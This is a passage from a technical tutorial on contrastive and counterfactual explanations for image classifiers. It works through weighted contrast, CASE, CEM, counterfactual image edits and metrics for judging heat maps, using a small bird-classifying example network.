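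In 2022, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed comparing a class with all its rivals at once, giving the most probable rivals the most weight. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reimplemented this method, known as weighted contrast. If φ(c) is the map for class c, the weighted contrast for class P is

φ(P) − Σ α(c)φ(c), with α(c) = p(c) / (1 − p(P)),

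where the sum leaves out P. The weights α(c) are the probabilities the other classes would have if P weren't on the list. For "spoonbill", they are 0.982 for the flamingo and 0.018 for the fox, and the map is [0.22, 7.93; 0.07, 0.07].

No one has to program this subtraction, because softmax already performs it. The gradient of P's probability is

∂p(P)/∂A = p(P)(1 − p(P)) × [∂y(P)/∂A − Σ α(c) ∂y(c)/∂A].

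The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast, and the factor in front only changes the scale. Starting Grad-CAM from the probability instead of the logit therefore makes it a contrastive method, which is why the peak of the spoonbill map moved from the body to the beak. A program that starts from the probability by mistake still produces a reasonable map, but the map explains why the class was chosen over the others rather than what raised its own logit.

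The method is also related to Contrast-CAM. The gradient of −log p(Q) is the gradient of p(Q) divided by −p(Q), so Contrast-CAM's map for Q is, apart from scale, the weighted contrast for Q with its signs reversed. Contrast-CAM therefore shows what counts against a class, whereas the weighted contrast shows what supports it against the other classes.

### What the reproduction found

Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main numerical results. They trained a VGG-16 to recognize 200 kinds of birds and selected images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred the regions where a Grad-CAM map was not positive. Before blurring, the top class had on average 71% of the two leading classes' combined probability. Blurring raised this share to 75% when the map came from the logit and 86% when it came from the probability. With maps for the second class, that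 class's share rose from 29% to 46% using the logit and 76% using the probability.

They add that this advantage is unsurprising, since the test measures probabilities and one of the methods starts from a probability. They also see weighted contrast as more an explanation of an existing practice than an invention, because the Grad-CAM paper had already mentioned starting from the probability.

Other parts were harder to reproduce. The original paper had no link to code, one of its equations contained errors, and it gave the limit on pixel changes as 0.001 when the experiments had used 0.003. The new heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because the two teams drew them differently.

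The advantage mostly disappeared when one class dominated. For images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave 98% with either method. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that many unlikely classes then share the weight and their maps cancel out. The weights α(c) depend only on the other classes' logits, so a high probability for P isn't enough to cause this. If the spoonbill's logit were 14 instead of 4, the flamingo would still have a weight of 0.982. But the factor p(P)(1 − p(P)) would fall from 0.106 to about 0.000006, and gradients this small can cause numerical problems. Contrast-CAM avoids these as long as Q is an unlikely class.

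For vision transformers, most of the Grad-CAM maps made little sense, probably because a transformer's later layers don't preserve the arrangement of the image as well. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better. For a plate of food, it marked the rice for one class and the noodles for another. Starting from the probability made the maps more detailed.

### CASE

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues introduced along with their class-sensitivity test, doesn't let the user choose Q. It looks up which three classes the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of images, and averages the gradients of their logits. It then removes from the target's gradient g the part that points in the same direction as this average ḡ:

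g⊥ = g − (g·ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ.

Here g·ḡ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Multiplying the remaining gradient by the activations and applying a ReLU gives the heat map.

This differs from subtracting the other class, as the small network shows. With "flamingo" as the only contrast class, the spoonbill's weights are (2, 2, 1) and the flamingo's are (2, −2, 1). Their dot product is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 and ‖ḡ‖² is 9, so CASE subtracts only one ninth of the flamingo's gradient. The resulting map, [7.11, 4.44; 1.78, 1.78], still peaks on the body. The two birds share the body and the water, but their opposite beak weights make the full gradients nearly orthogonal.

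If the beak weights were 0.5 and −0.5, the gradients would be much more alike. CASE would subtract 90% of the flamingo's gradient, and the resulting map, [0.76, 1.90; 0.19, 0.19], would peak on the beak. The method therefore isolates a difference between classes best when that difference is small compared with what the classes share. This may be common in real networks, where similar classes often have similar weights, and CASE passed the class-sensitivity test on all four networks.

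Williamson and colleagues also covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet-50, it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ did too, but its value in their table, 0.102, is lower than CASE's. They point out that the features that separate two classes aren't always those that affect the probability most.

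Using one, five or ten contrast classes instead of three made little difference. The paper compares CASE only with methods without built-in contrast, so it doesn't show whether CASE is better than Contrast-CAM, CLRP or simple subtraction. CASE also needs an extra backward pass for each contrast class.

### Comparing the methods on the small network

All these methods except CLRP take a weighted sum of the gradients of the class logits, and they differ only in the coefficients. The table shows these coefficients and the resulting maps, before the ReLU and the division by 4. It also includes mean contrast, which subtracts the average of all the other classes.

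| Method | Spoonbill | Flamingo | Fox | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM for spoonbill | 1 | 0 | 0 | [8, 4; 2, 2] |
| Counterfactual-CAM for spoonbill | −1 | 0 | 0 | [−8, −4; −2, −2] |
| Difference from flamingo | 1 | −1 | 0 | [0, 8; 0, 0] |
| Contrast-CAM toward flamingo | 0.879 | −0.881 | 0.002 | [−0.03, 7.04; −0.01, −0.01] |
| Weighted contrast for spoonbill | 1 | −0.982 | −0.018 | [0.22, 7.93; 0.07, 0.07] |
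| Mean contrast for spoonbill | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | [6, 6; 2, 2] |
| CASE with flamingo | 1 | −0.11 | 0 | [7.11, 4.44; 1.78, 1.78] |

The multiples add up to zero in the rows for Contrast-CAM, weighted contrast, mean contrast and the difference from flamingo. In these rows, a feature that raises every logit equally cancels out, as it does in softmax. CAM, Counterfactual-CAM and CASE don't have this property.

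Mean contrast includes the subtraction but still marks the body as strongly as the beak, because half of the comparison is with a fox. Eriksson and colleagues found that on real images, mean contrast looked almost the same as no contrast. The choice of rivals therefore matters as much as the subtraction. The ornithologist has named one rival, so the difference between the two logits fits her question best. If she wanted to know what set "spoonbill" apart from its likeliest rivals, she could start from its probability, which weights each rival by the probability the network gives it.

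## Showing what change to the image would change the decision

Subtracting the flamingo's class activation map from the spoonbill's leaves only the beak, but covering the beak gives both birds a logit of 3 and so doesn't make the network choose "flamingo". No photograph could make this network prefer "flamingo" to "spoonbill", because the two birds' weights differ only on the beak channel, whose activation can't drop below zero.

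The outcome is different if we include the extra channel for S-shaped necks from the previous section, which has a weight of 2 for "flamingo" and 0 for the other classes. If we remove the beak and paint in a neck that gives one cell of this channel an activation of 2, the spoonbill's logit is 3 and the flamingo's is 4, so the decision flips. No heat map of the original photograph can show this addition, not even Counterfactual-CAM, which addresses "What if not P?" without changing the image. The tests for heat maps have the same limitation. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) scores contrastive maps by blacking out the marked pixels, which can't show the effect of adding a neck.

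Some targeted methods return either an edit to the photograph or a counterfactual image, which is a complete altered copy that the network assigns to another class.

### CEM: what is present and what is absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Explanations based on the Missing* from medicine. A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient has a cough and a fever but no chills. The cough and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing chills are a pertinent negative. Given an image x with predicted class P, their contrastive explanations method (CEM) searches for both.

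A pertinent negative is a small addition δ that would change the prediction. CEM finds it by minimizing

c · max(y(P) − y(R), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖².

Here y(P) is the score of P for the altered image x + δ, and y(R) is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls as y(R) rises relative to y(P), and stops falling once y(R) exceeds y(P) by κ. The next two terms penalize the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of their squares. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce natural images. It reproduces unnatural ones poorly, so the last term discourages unnatural results. The constants c, β and γ set the strength of the terms.

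For a pertinent positive, δ is a small part of the image that is enough for the network to predict P. The network's input is δ alone, so δ replaces x + δ in the formula, and the first term becomes c · max(y(R) − y(P), −κ). Here δ may contain only what is already in the image, whereas for a pertinent negative it may only add to the image.

In one example, a network recognized a handwritten 3. The pertinent positive was a thinner 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. On a black background, it is clear what counts as adding something. Dhurandhar and colleagues didn't test colour photographs, but they suggest treating the most common pixel value in them as empty.

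Dhurandhar and colleagues report that every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This shows that the search works, but not that the explanations are good, since the search is designed to find these outcomes. The search is also slow, because CEM tries nine values of c with 1,000 optimization steps each. These steps use gradients, although AlRegib and Prabhushankar's table lists CEM as a method that does not.

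### The choice of distance

In the small network, the beak alone gives logits of 1 for "spoonbill", −1 for "flamingo" and 0 for "fox", so it is a pertinent positive. A pertinent negative must add enough neck activation to overcome the spoonbill's lead of 2. Each unit of neck activation raises the flamingo's logit by 0.5, so the additions must total slightly more than 4. The absolute changes add up to about 4 whether they all go into one cell or are spread evenly over four, but the squares add up to about 16 for one cell and only about 4 for four cells. The squared penalty is therefore lower for a faint trace of neck across the whole picture, which few viewers would recognize as a neck. CEM relies on the autoencoder to prevent such results.

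The distance measure also matters if the method is allowed to remove features. Removing one unit of beak closes the gap by 1, twice as much as adding one unit of neck. If we minimize the absolute changes, the best edit removes the whole beak and adds a trace of neck to break the tie. If we minimize the squared changes, it halves the beak and adds just over 0.5 of neck activation to each of the four cells. The first edit suggests that the beak is decisive and the second suggests a mixture of small differences, although both explain the same network and photograph.

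### Swapping in parts of another photograph

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take their additions from a real photograph. They choose a second image, the distractor, which the network already assigns to the contrast class Q. The search then has three steps:

1. Run both images through the convolutional layers. Each cell of the resulting grids holds one activation per channel.
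2. Replace one cell of the original's grid with one cell of the distractor's, run the remaining layers and record the log-probability of Q. Do this for every pair of cells.
3. Keep the best swap. If the network still doesn't predict Q, repeat the search without the cells already used.

Suppose the distractor shows a flamingo with its neck at the top left (activation 2), its body at the top right (activation 4) and water along the bottom. With four cells in each grid, there are 16 possible swaps. The best one puts the neck where the spoonbill's beak was. This single swap lowers the spoonbill logit from 4 to 3 and raises the flamingo logit from 2 to 4, which changes the decision to flamingo.

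For a 7×7 grid, each edit takes up to 49 × 49 = 2,401 evaluations, but each evaluation runs only the layers after the grid. Goyal and colleagues tested a VGG-16 on photographs of 200 bird species. Flipping the decision took an average of 5.3 edits when Q was a similar species and 7.4 when it was random. The search took between one and two seconds per image. A faster version, which chooses each swap by gradient descent, found the same swap as the full search in about 80% of cases.

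The explanation depends more on Q than on the particular distractor photograph. The best edit fell on the same cell of the original 78% of the time when the distractors were different photographs of the same species, but only 42% of the time when they were photographs of different species.

However, the method doesn't require the two cells to show the same part of the bird. In Goyal and colleagues' results, they did so only 20% of the time, and one edit replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) objects that such mismatches can produce nonsensical explanations, and looks for swaps between regions with similar meanings. Goyal and colleagues also illustrate their edits with composites of the two photographs. The search swaps activations, so it doesn't establish that the network would assign the composite to Q.

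### Teaching people to recognize birds

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people learn. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two bird species from nine training photographs. After a wrong answer, one group saw the regions the method had picked out in both birds, another saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. Participants then classified five new photographs from memory. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, completed about six sessions each.

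| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" only | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 78.77% |

The results are in the expected order, but the evidence is weak. Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence in the advantage over no explanation and 51% in the advantage over Grad-CAM, both well below the usual 95%. They call for further study of the Grad-CAM comparison. In a smaller test, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with the counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without.

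In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to show how an image would look if it belonged to another category. They report that these images were significantly better than traditional approaches at teaching people to distinguish similar classes. But according to the *DIFFusion Demo*, the method learns its edits from the differences between two groups of images, so the edits can teach someone about birds, for example, without showing what any particular classifier has learned about them.

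### Editing with a diffusion model

Most current methods generate the altered image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. To edit the photograph, a program adds some noise to it and the model then removes the noise, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards Q.

The classifier learned from clean images, but the intermediate images are noisy. DiME, an early method, runs the denoising to the end at every step to get a clean image, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one go, which is faster but less accurate. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by building a classifier into the diffusion model, and lets users switch concepts on and off. It explains the built-in classifier, so it doesn't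 help someone understand a separate, already trained network.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the amount of noise fixed. Their method mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and then repeats the following steps up to 15 times:

1. Find the pixels to which the logit of Q is most sensitive, using SmoothGrad. For smiles, the program takes the top 5%, keeps the largest connected region and enlarges it slightly.
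2. Adjust the noisy image in this region so that the class moves towards Q, with penalties for departing from the original.
3. Predict a clean image in one step and blend it into the original photograph, again only in this region.
4. Stop if the probability of Q has reached 0.85.

The amount of noise limits what the method can change. In a test on smiles, the method flipped only 87.3% of the decisions with 20% noise. With 80% noise it flipped 99.9%, but the images were much less realistic.

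Restricting the edit to one region keeps the rest of the photograph intact, but requires choosing the region. *MaskDiME* (2026), an earlier method by four of the same researchers, also uses the classifier's gradients to choose it. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues present RCSB, which lets the user draw the region. The ornithologist could use it to test whether changing the neck alone would be enough to change the decision.

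### Validity, closeness and realism

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) groups the usual measures under three criteria. Validity is whether the decision changes, closeness is how little else changes, and realism is how natural the image looks. Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on portraits, where the task was to add or remove a smile. Their comparison includes DiVE, which predates the diffusion methods, and a version of ACE, which starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful.

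| Method | Decisions flipped | Facial attributes changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | – | 7.41 | 107.0 |
| DiME | 97.0% | 2.63 | 18.10 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 1.56 | 3.21 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 1.22 | 3.04 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.22 | 1.98 |

A second network counts the attributes, such as hair colour or glasses. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of edited and real images, and lower values are better. FiRe edited 1,000 smaller portraits in 6.37 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time, but training FiRe's generator beforehand took 20.4 hours on four GPUs.

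The images have clearly become more realistic, but none of these columns measures faithfulness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals a classifier's flaw is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't. The flip rate doesn't establish faithfulness either, because some ways of flipping a decision explain very little.

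### Edits and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer, like the panda that a network labelled a "busby". A method that looks for the smallest change that flips a decision can easily produce one. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and say that they differ in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent.

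*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the two differ in how the new label relates to the true one, and in how strictly the altered image has to stay close to the original. The first difference matters when a network relabels an altered picture of a spoonbill as "flamingo". The network is wrong if the changes are few and invisible, but the label may be correct if they give the bird an S-shaped neck.

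An edit can be useful even if the new label is wrong. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on portraits where a copyright tag in the corner tended to accompany a smile. If removing the tag changes the label from "smiling" to "not smiling", the new label is wrong because the person is still smiling, but the edit shows an auditor that the network relies on the tag.

According to Bender and colleagues, keeping the images realistic with a generative model does not rule out adversarial edits, because a classifier's output can also fluctuate erratically among realistic images. They tested this by training a copy of each classifier from different initial weights to imitate the original, and counting how many of the successful edits also flipped the copy's decision. An edit that exploits a quirk of the original's weights should not flip the copy's decision. Their own method, SCE, searches for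 edits using the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier.

| Method | Hair colour: flipped | Of these, also flipped the copy | Smile with tag: flipped | Of these, also flipped the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

For the portraits with tags, DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only about 11% of all its attempts also flipped the copy. The test may favour SCE somewhat, since SCE searches on an imitation of the classifier. On smiles without tags, ACE did better than SCE, with 98.0% of its successful edits flipping the copy, compared with 92.6% of SCE's. Zeng and colleagues don't report this measure, so we can't tell how many of FiRe's successful edits would also flip the copy.

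### The classifier or the generator

A realistic edit can also include changes that don't affect the classifier's decision. Suppose most of the flamingos in a generator's training images stand in deep water. To turn the bird into a flamingo, the generator removes the beak, adds the neck and doubles the water activations. In the small network, the extra water raises both birds' logits by 1, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But a viewer who sees only the two photographs would reasonably conclude that the network associates deep water with flamingos.

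*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that an altered image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, or artefacts of the optimization. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) adds that an external encoder can introduce its own bias. The 2026 paper avoids a generator by building its edits from regions already identified as causes of the classifier's decisions in other images. The results are meant to show how the classifier behaves, not what a disease would plausibly look like.

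He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave out the classifier. They learn which features distinguish two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, and swap only those features. They see leaving out the classifier as an advantage because its biases then have less influence on the resulting images. But an explanation of a classifier should often reveal those biases, so the method is at a disadvantage for that purpose.

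When a generator alters the image, it helps to undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier again. Restoring the original water would not change the difference between the scores for the two birds, but restoring the beak and removing the neck would return the classification to "spoonbill".

### More than one answer

Several edits may be equally small. If the network had another channel for black-tipped bills, with the same weights as the neck channel, adding either feature after removing the beak would change the decision to "flamingo". A method that returns one image would show only one of these edits, and which one might depend on the random noise it started from.

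SCE generates several images and prevents each new one from repeating the changes in the earlier ones. For a classifier of blond hair, it produced one edit that darkened the hair and another that altered masculine or feminine features. The second edit revealed that the classifier also relied on the person's apparent sex. Bender and colleagues also question whether the smallest change is the best one. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to unrelated pixels may flip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier to understand.

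A newer method, DiDAE, makes a separate edit for each feature. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) represent an image by its embedding in a large pretrained network. They move this embedding along one direction, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder, and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. The edit takes a single step and needs no gradients, and they report that it is up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier methods.

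To find out which features a particular classifier uses, they rank the directions by how often the edited pictures flip its decision. For a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, one of the highest-ranked directions was automatically labelled "tracks". The pictures showed that this label was too broad, because the classifier responded to a central view down a track receding into the distance rather than to rails wherever they appeared.

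## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

The pictures were enough to show that the label "tracks" was too broad, but other faults in an explanation aren't visible. For example, a single heat map doesn't show whether the map for another class would look the same.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar sort evaluations into three kinds, according to the part that people play in them:

- In direct human evaluation, people judge the explanations or use them for a task.
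- In indirect application evaluation, a program compares the explanations with human data from another task, such as boxes that annotators drew around objects.
- In targeted network evaluation, a program alters the image according to the explanation and runs the network again. ("Targeted" has nothing to do with targeted explanations here.)

The borders are loose. The 2022 paper counts a test on masked images as an application evaluation, whereas the course counts it as a network evaluation. Each kind of evaluation can establish something different for each group of explanations:

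| Group | People judge or use it | Comparison with annotations | Network run on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Can a viewer predict a channel's response? | Is the channel active where annotators marked a beak? | Does removing the beak lower the activation? |
| Direct | Does a viewer notice a fault in the network? | Does the map mark the object? | Does the marked region affect the class score? |
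| Targeted | Can a viewer tell which class the map is for? | Does the map mark the object in question? | Does the region or edit affect one class's score more than the other's? |

Only the last column tests faithfulness directly. The first two depend partly on what people find convincing or relevant, which may not be what the network uses.

### Deletion and insertion

The best-known network tests are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE. Deletion works as follows:

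1. Rank the pixels by their importance on the heat map.
2. Remove the most important pixels and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Remove the next most important pixels as well, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

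The small network has two plausible heat maps to compare. The CAM for "spoonbill" ranks the body first, then the beak, then the two water cells. The weighted contrast map ranks the beak first, then the body, then the water. Deleting one cell at a time gives these probabilities:

| Share removed | CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| 25% | 0.844 | 0.498 |
| 50% | 0.468 | 0.468 |
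| 75% | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for CAM is 0.25 × (0.879/2 + 0.844 + 0.468 + 0.422 + 0.333/2) = 0.585. For weighted contrast it is 0.499, which is better. Weighted contrast also has a better insertion score, 0.753 compared with 0.709 for CAM.

If we record the spoonbill's logit instead of its probability, the order reverses, with deletion areas of 1.375 for CAM and 1.625 for weighted contrast. Each map does best on the output it explains, so CAM's worse score on the probability doesn't make it wrong. A deletion score is a fair test only if it measures the output that the heat map explains.

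The fill also affects the score, so scores from papers with different fills aren't comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion, and they note that the blurred start raises every method's score. Prabhushankar and AlRegib start from a uniform grey image in their course, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts from a black one.

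*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original. It also finds that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours maps that spread over secondary evidence. The paper says this explains why RISE does well on insertion and why its own method does best on deletion. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, complain that many metrics began as by-products of new explanation methods and were used by the inventors to show their methods' advantages.

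An explanation can also score well by exploiting the test. A program that searched directly for the pixels whose removal lowers the probability fastest would do very well on deletion, even if removing them only confused the network. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) examines such metrics from this adversarial angle.

An older test compares a heat map with an occlusion map of the same image. Selvaraju and colleagues ran it on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of the three, but even its correlation with occlusion is weak.

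### Necessity and sufficiency

According to Prabhushankar and AlRegib, deletion approximates a test of necessity and insertion a test of sufficiency. A feature is necessary if the network no longer predicts the class without it, and sufficient if the network predicts the class from that feature alone.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, turn both ideas into numbers. If p is the class's probability for the full image, then

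necessity = (p − p without the feature) / p, and sufficiency = p with only the feature / p.

On the small network, these formulas give:

| Region | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Body | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Water | 0.01 | 0.53 |

The sufficiency values look high partly because even an empty image would score 0.38. The beak ranks first for both sufficiency and necessity, but the rankings can differ. If a photograph shows two spoonbills, for example, each bird may be sufficient without being necessary.

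Xuan and colleagues draw two heat maps, one showing the features necessary for the network's label and the other showing the features sufficient for it. In a photograph labelled "gull", the wing was necessary and the head sufficient. In one labelled "dog-sled", the sled was necessary and the dog sufficient. The researchers divide the credit among features that act together by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations with the others, which gives its Shapley value.

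Deletion and insertion curves are cumulative, so they only approximate these properties. For the CAM's curve, the program removes the beak only after the body, so the curve doesn't show the effect of removing the beak alone.

### Masked images and large maps

A simpler test keeps the marked region, covers the rest and checks whether the network still predicts the same class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this kind of test to compare Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM. As Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn, such a test favours large maps, and a map that marks the whole image would get a perfect score.

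Deletion and insertion reduce this problem by ranking the pixels, but Prabhushankar and AlRegib object that they encourage scattered pixels that people can't read as shapes. Their alternative measures how much information the marked region contains. It covers every pixel scored below a threshold, compresses the remaining picture with a Huffman code, and divides the compressed size by that of the original. This is repeated for several thresholds, and the network's accuracy is plotted against the ratio. A good map keeps accuracy high even when the ratio is low.

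This is a more reasonable measure of size than area, since a large patch of plain sky contains little information. But Prabhushankar and AlRegib concede that it leaves out context, such as the water around the bird. They also introduced it in the same paper as Causal-CAM, which does well on it, so Wang and Wang's complaint applies here too.

### Removing pixels and retraining

As with occlusion, all these scores may change only because the altered image looks unusual. ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses this by also removing the pixels the heat maps rank as most important from the training images, then training a new network on the altered images. The new network's accuracy should be low if the heat maps marked the information that separates the classes.

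The new network may, however, learn to use different features from the old one. Suppose ROAR removes the beak from every photograph of a spoonbill or a flamingo. The new network could learn to tell the birds apart by their necks, which the old network did not use, and its accuracy would hardly fall. The heat maps would then score poorly even though they correctly showed that the old network relied on the beak. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, for example if the hole in every flamingo photograph is S-shaped.

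Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, chose not to use ROAR because it requires retraining and measures the model's performance rather than its predictions. They mention a newer test, F-Fidelity, that needs only fine-tuning, though even that isn't always practical. ROAR is more useful for finding which pixels carry information about a class than for checking one network's explanation.

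### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a heat map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside the box that an annotator drew around the object. The final score is the share of hits in each class, averaged over the classes.

Petsiuk and colleagues use the pointing game but argue that it can't test faithfulness. If a network recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a map that correctly marks the road scores a miss. In the small network, if the water weight for "spoonbill" were 5 instead of 1, the CAM would have a value of 10 in each water cell and 8 on the body. Its peak would fall on the water and score a miss, even though the map accurately shows what the network used.

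Selvaraju and colleagues added an option to reject a class. They drew maps for a network's five most probable classes. A map for an absent class counted as a hit if its highest value stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and an earlier method, c-MWP, scored 60.30%. This variant also penalizes methods that mark something for every class, but a network may have real evidence for an object that isn't in the image.

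Arrighi and colleagues used exact outlines of the objects instead of boxes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with the usual cross-entropy loss and with two losses that teach a network to place images of the same class close together. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the object in 84% of cases with cross-entropy, and in 85% and 67% with the other two losses. Arrighi and colleagues consider these results too noisy to rank because the standard deviations lie between 0.36 and 0.47. But these standard deviations describe the spread between single images, and any yes-or-no score with an average of 0.84 has a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16) ≈ 0.37. The averages may be much more precise.

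The course uses the name "pointing game" for a different task, in which people sharpen parts of a blurred photograph until they can answer a question about it. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps of the areas people sharpened for 1,374 pairs of questions and images. The rank correlation was 0.136, compared with zero for random maps.

Human data also vary in quality. Prabhushankar and AlRegib paid crowd workers to mark geological faults in 400 underground images. They gave the workers an instructional video and repeated some images to check for consistency, but the workers still disagreed widely. With specialist images like these, a heat map's score may depend on which annotator's marks it is compared with.

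### Studies with people

AlRegib and Prabhushankar criticize how researchers use human evaluation. Most papers show only a few heat maps, which may have been picked because they look good. In their 2022 paper, AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that ten of the methods they review rely on direct human evaluation (their table marks 13), and that only three of those involved randomized trials with people: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Goyal and colleagues' method.

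The Grad-CAM study is the course's main example. According to the course, 43 crowd workers compared explanations for 90 pairs of images and questions, and according to the 2022 paper, the images came from ImageNet. In the original study, Selvaraju and colleagues instead used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, each containing exactly two labelled kinds of object. They drew maps for both classes and asked the workers which of the two each map showed. With 90 pairs of an image and a class, four methods and nine answers for each map, they collected 3,240 answers.

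The workers named the right class for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps, 53.33% of the deconvolution maps and 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps. Guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so even the best result is modest. The study tested whether people can tell which class a map is for, which is sensible for a targeted explanation, but it didn't test whether the maps were faithful. Guided Grad-CAM later failed Adebayo and colleagues' parameter randomization test.

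In a second experiment, 54 workers saw one map from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, the more accurate network, for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model. The workers may also have preferred the tidier picture, and we can't tell these explanations apart with only two networks.

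Studies that give people a task are more informative than ratings. The wolf and husky experiment measured whether LIME helps people find a fault. The teaching studies by Goyal and colleagues and by Chiquier and colleagues measured what people learned about the classes. Neither shows that someone can predict or correct a classifier's mistakes. To test that, a study would have to ask participants to guess the network's output for new images, with and without heat maps, just as the feature visualization studies asked participants to guess a channel's activation.

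### The COVID-19 scan

Two kinds of evaluation can conflict, as in AlRegib and Prabhushankar's example of a COVID-19 patient's scan. They compared Grad-CAM with Causal-CAM, which uses contrastive and counterfactual maps to estimate the context and separate it from the object's features.

Both maps missed the affected region, yet the network classified the scan correctly from the highlighted parts alone, and it was more confident when given the parts Causal-CAM highlighted. Causal-CAM therefore scores better on masking, deletion and insertion, although a doctor would reject both maps.

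They present the case as a failure of the metrics, because the scores don't show that the network uses the wrong features. This criticism is fair if the evaluation is meant to decide whether a hospital should rely on the classifier.

The metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, so if the network did not use the lesion, a faithful map should miss it and score well. On this reading, the scores were correct and the problem was in the network, which agrees with AlRegib and Prabhushankar's conclusion that it had learned the wrong features. A metric that gave maps lower scores for missing the lesion would have favoured a map that obscured this problem.

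The second reading is more convincing, but the test shows only that the highlighted parts were sufficient for the prediction, not that the lesion was unnecessary. One could test that by covering only the lesion and seeing whether the probability falls. One could also try random masks of the same size, since the network might label almost any masked scan "COVID-19".

### Scores for contrastive and counterfactual explanations

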